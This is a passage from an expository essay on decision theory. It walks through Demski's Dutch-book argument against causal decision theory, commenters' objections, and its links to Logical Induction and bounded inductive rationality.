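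Suppose that as she chooses, he will offer her $1 to take the opposite side of the ticket, so that if she opens the top drawer, she owes him $10 minus whatever she finds there. She will accept whether or not she already holds a ticket, because at that moment she values the obligation at zero. Beforehand, though, she expects it to cost her $3 on average. She therefore expects to lose $2 if she refuses the first ticket. If she buys it, the ticket cancels the obligation and she loses exactly $1. She buys it to protect herself from a choice she expects to make later, like the buyer who pays to cancel Tuesday's sale, even though she would lose nothing by refusing both offers.

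One commenter argued that the trader may no longer want to sell, because buying the ticket can change what she expects to do. In the drawer example, if she keeps the ticket and opens the top drawer, she ends up with $10 whatever is inside, or $8 after paying for the ticket. Suppose this made her certain that she would open the top drawer. She would then think it 80% likely to be empty, and both of her estimates would be $4. The ticket would be worth $6, so she would not sell it for $1.

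But someone who follows CDT can't remain certain. Like the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, she would want to switch once she was sure of her choice, because the bottom drawer would then be worth $16 to her and the top drawer with the ticket only $10. Her deliberation settles only when the two drawers seem equally good, and then she values the ticket at zero again. Demski replied that the bookmaker can shrink the bet, for example by multiplying the payoffs by 0.001, until it is too small to affect what she does. He admitted that this wasn't completely convincing.

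Another commenter understood CDT as a rule for making decisions, not for forming beliefs. On this view, the trader never believes that she will find $10 on average in the drawer she opens, but she can sell the ticket without believing it. The sale is part of the choice, so "open the top drawer and sell" is one of her available acts, and CDT ranks it above "open the top drawer and keep the ticket". Demski explained that CDT treats any bet placed as part of a decision the same way it treats the decision itself.

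Demski argues that the trader makes no new observation between the two offers. A defender of CDT might say that the trader does learn something, because in considering an act she treats it as the one she will do. Demski replies that considering an act is not the same as learning that one will do it. Even if the trader did learn something, that wouldn't excuse the trades. Like Ruth waiting for the forecast, she can't reasonably expect bad news whatever happens, yet she values the ticket at $3 beforehand and knows that she will value it at nothing with either drawer.

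Alex Mennen asked in a comment why the trader doesn't know what she will do. CDT prescribes a definite choice, so a person who follows it could work out her own action. If she is certain that she will open the bottom drawer, her two estimates for that drawer are both $4, and she has no reason to buy a ticket on the top one. Demski accepts that his argument then applies only to the act she is sure of. Someone who is certain to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem is therefore safe from the bet, since CDT and EDT give the same value for taking both and differ only on the value of taking one.

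She may be uncertain because she expects relevant information before she chooses. Mennen argues that the bookmaker will then have trouble writing the ticket. If he uses her causal estimate from before the news, she may want to keep the ticket. If she learns, for example, that the prize is $12 instead of $20, each drawer is worth $6 to her. A ticket that pays $10 minus whatever she finds then adds $4 to the value of opening the top drawer, so she won't sell it for $1. If he instead uses her causal estimate at the time she chooses, she won't buy the ticket, because it would have value only if she did something that seemed worse to her at the time, and she knows she won't.

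Demski replies that a person can follow a definite rule without knowing what it will recommend. Working out the recommendation takes time, and a person with limited time can be uncertain about the result, as she can about a distant digit of π. This seems right for real people and computer programs. But the argument then applies to a person who is still uncertain at the moment of choice, and an idealised follower of CDT might not be.

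### When something else makes the choice

Designers of learning programs sometimes force a program to try every act with a small probability so that it learns what each one does. This gives each act a positive probability, but Mennen argues that it also prevents a sure loss.

Suppose the trader prefers act *b*, which is worth $12, but has a 10% chance of being forced to do act *a*. Her causal estimate for *a* is $10 and her evidential estimate is $4, so a ticket on *a* is worth 0.1 × $6 = $0.60 to her. She buys it for $0.40. When she chooses, she picks *b* and sells the ticket for $0.20. If she is forced to do *a*, neither her choice nor the sale takes effect.

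| What happens | Chance | Result of the trades |
|---|---|---|
| She does *b* and sells the ticket | 90% | −$0.20 |
| She is made to do *a* and still has the ticket | 10% | +$5.60 on average |

On average she gains $0.38. She sells the ticket when it is worthless and keeps it when it is valuable. Most of the other objections are that she would not make both trades. Here she makes them as planned, and the objection is that she doesn't lose in every state.

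The bookmaker wouldn't gain by letting her decide in advance whether to sell the ticket if she is made to do *a*. She would decide to keep it, because she would use the evidential estimate of what happens when her chosen act fails.

Demski agrees that she escapes the Dutch book, but he thinks CDT is still bad advice for her. He distinguishes the procedure a person follows from the standard by which we judge her acts. Philosophers treat CDT as a standard for everyone, including people who don't follow it, and by that standard "do *a* and sell the ticket" is better than "do *a* and keep it". He makes a similar point about acts with zero probability, where the bookmaker could pay the trader to accept a ticket on such an act and then charge her to cancel it. She would never do the act, so the bookmaker couldn't be sure of a profit, but CDT would still rank doing it and paying him above doing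 it without paying. This is a weaker objection, because nobody loses money.

The 2019 version had a similar problem. A commenter, Diffractor, described an agent who must go left or right. Going left is worth 0 and going right is worth −10, and a cosmic ray that scrambles the agent's decision lowers the payoff by 1,000. The agent intends to go left, so if it goes right, a ray has almost certainly hit it. The causal estimate for going right is therefore about −10, and the evidential estimate is about −1,010.

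Diffractor argued that to exploit the difference, a bookmaker has to get the agent to go right, perhaps by offering it 12 units if it does so without being hit by a cosmic ray. But going right would then be the best option and no longer a sign of having been hit, so the two estimates would agree and the bookmaker would have nothing to exploit. Diffractor concluded that the Dutch book works in Death in Damascus but not in every case where CDT and EDT differ.

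Demski replied with a bet too small to change the agent's mind. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Before the decision, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 units if a ray hits it and it goes right. The agent buys because the ticket is worth about two millionths. As it decides to go left, it sells the ticket for a tenth of a millionth, since the ticket pays nothing if it goes left, and so loses nine tenths of a millionth overall. But the loss is certain only if the sale still goes through when a ray hits. If the ray overrides the whole decision, including the sale, the agent goes right, still holding the ticket, and collects 2 units. Mennen's objection to forced acts therefore applies here too.

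### What the two estimates should do

All this looks like an argument for EDT, and Demski connects it with a simple argument for that theory by the researcher Paul Christiano. A person choosing between two acts is choosing between what she expects given that she picks one and what she expects given that she picks the other. Whichever drawer the trader opens, she will find $4 on average. She never expects to receive the $10 average that CDT uses, so it is hard to see why that figure should guide her choice.

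But Demski concludes only that the two estimates should agree for any act with a positive probability. A person whose estimates agree in this way could still evaluate her acts by supposing that she performs them. Demski leaves room for CDT partly because it can evaluate acts that have zero probability, for which the evidential estimate is undefined. He also thinks that a version of CDT whose estimates match the evidential ones does better than EDT in a puzzle called Troll Bridge, where an agent who relies directly on conditional expectations refuses to cross a bridge it could safely cross.

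The requirement can also count against taking one box. Demski points out that a person's act is evidence about a prediction only if the predictor knows something about her choice that she doesn't. If she already knows as much about her inclinations as the predictor does, her act gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and even EDT recommends taking both. Timeless decision theory may still recommend taking one, because it treats the prediction as depending on her choice. Its followers would then have two different estimates, and the bookmaker could sell them a ticket.

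Demski responds to the objection that the book merely shows CDT to be inconsistent over time, which philosophers already knew, and that EDT has the same fault. Demski argues that EDT is consistent whenever payoffs depend only on what the person actually does. Her possible choices then form a tree, and each choice affects only the results further along its own branch. If she prefers an act when she reaches a branch, she also preferred it earlier, when the branch was only a possibility. The argument fails if a predictor rewards her for what she would have done on a different branch, as in Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. But it holds for the original Newcomb's problem and the drawers, so in those cases defenders of CDT can't excuse its inconsistency by saying that EDT is inconsistent too.

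### Small losses and unlimited ones

The less likely an agent thinks she is to perform the act, the less the bookmaker can take from her. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 95% of the time, and she gives herself a 1% chance of taking only the opaque box. Her evidential estimate for taking one box is $950,000 and her causal estimate is $59,000. A ticket on the difference is worth 0.01 × $891,000 = $8,910. If she instead gives herself a one-in-a-million chance, the ticket is worth about 90 cents.

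In the classical argument, a sure loss of 90 cents counts as much as one of $8,910, because either shows that something is wrong. Demski suggests a more lenient standard for people with limited time to think, taken from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). *Logical Induction* is about what it means to have sensible credences about mathematics before anyone has found the proofs. Ordinary coherence is too demanding for this, since it requires credence 1 in every theorem, even those nobody has proved.

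Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that posts a price each day for every mathematical claim and must buy or sell shares in the claim at that price. Each share pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until someone proves the claim, the trader has only spent money. Once it is proved, each of his shares is worth $1, and he gains another 50 cents every day forever. A trader exploits the reasoner if his possible losses are limited but his possible gains are not, judged at each stage by the outcomes that the proofs so far have not ruled out. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader can do this with a strategy that a computer can calculate reasonably quickly (in polynomial time).

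A Dutch book can meet this definition of exploitation if the trader can repeat it. In one example from Garrabrant and colleagues, somebody proves that at least one of two claims is true without proving either one individually. The trader buys ten shares in one claim at 20 cents each and ten in the other at 30 cents each. He pays $5 for shares worth at least $10. A reasoner can make this mistake a limited number of times, but it must not keep offering those prices forever. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets their requirement but say it is too inefficient to be practical.

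We can apply the same standard to the trader's two estimates. Suppose she faces a new choice every day, and her estimates for one of the acts always differ by $6.

| Probability of the act on day *n* | Most the bookmaker can take on day *n* | Total over all days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | $3 | Unlimited |
| 1/*n* | $6/*n* | Unlimited |
| 1/2ⁿ | $6/2ⁿ | $6 |

Whether her total loss has a limit depends on how quickly the act becomes rare. If its probability halves every day, she can keep the disagreement for ever and lose no more than $6 in total. If the probability falls only as 1/*n*, the daily loss still shrinks towards zero, but the total grows without limit.

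Demski conjectures that if an act's probability stays above some fixed level, the causal estimate should gradually approach the evidential one. He thinks a stronger result probably holds for acts that become rarer, provided that their probabilities sum to infinity. He hasn't proved either claim. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* sets prices but doesn't make decisions, so the result about mathematical claims doesn't carry over automatically.

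Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard for decisions themselves. Roughly, an agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose promises of high rewards prove true. If the trader met the predictor every day, a hypothesis's promise of $10 a day from the drawers would prove false, because she would find only about $4 on average.

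She finds this out only by opening drawers. Demski expects a patient person in a safe environment to test acts on which her two estimates disagree, because knowing which estimate is right is useful. Such tests would keep the acts from becoming too rare. But if she suspects that an act would do lasting harm, she has good reason never to try it, and her estimates may differ forever. Without experience of what follows the act, she would have little reason to trust the evidential estimate over the causal one.
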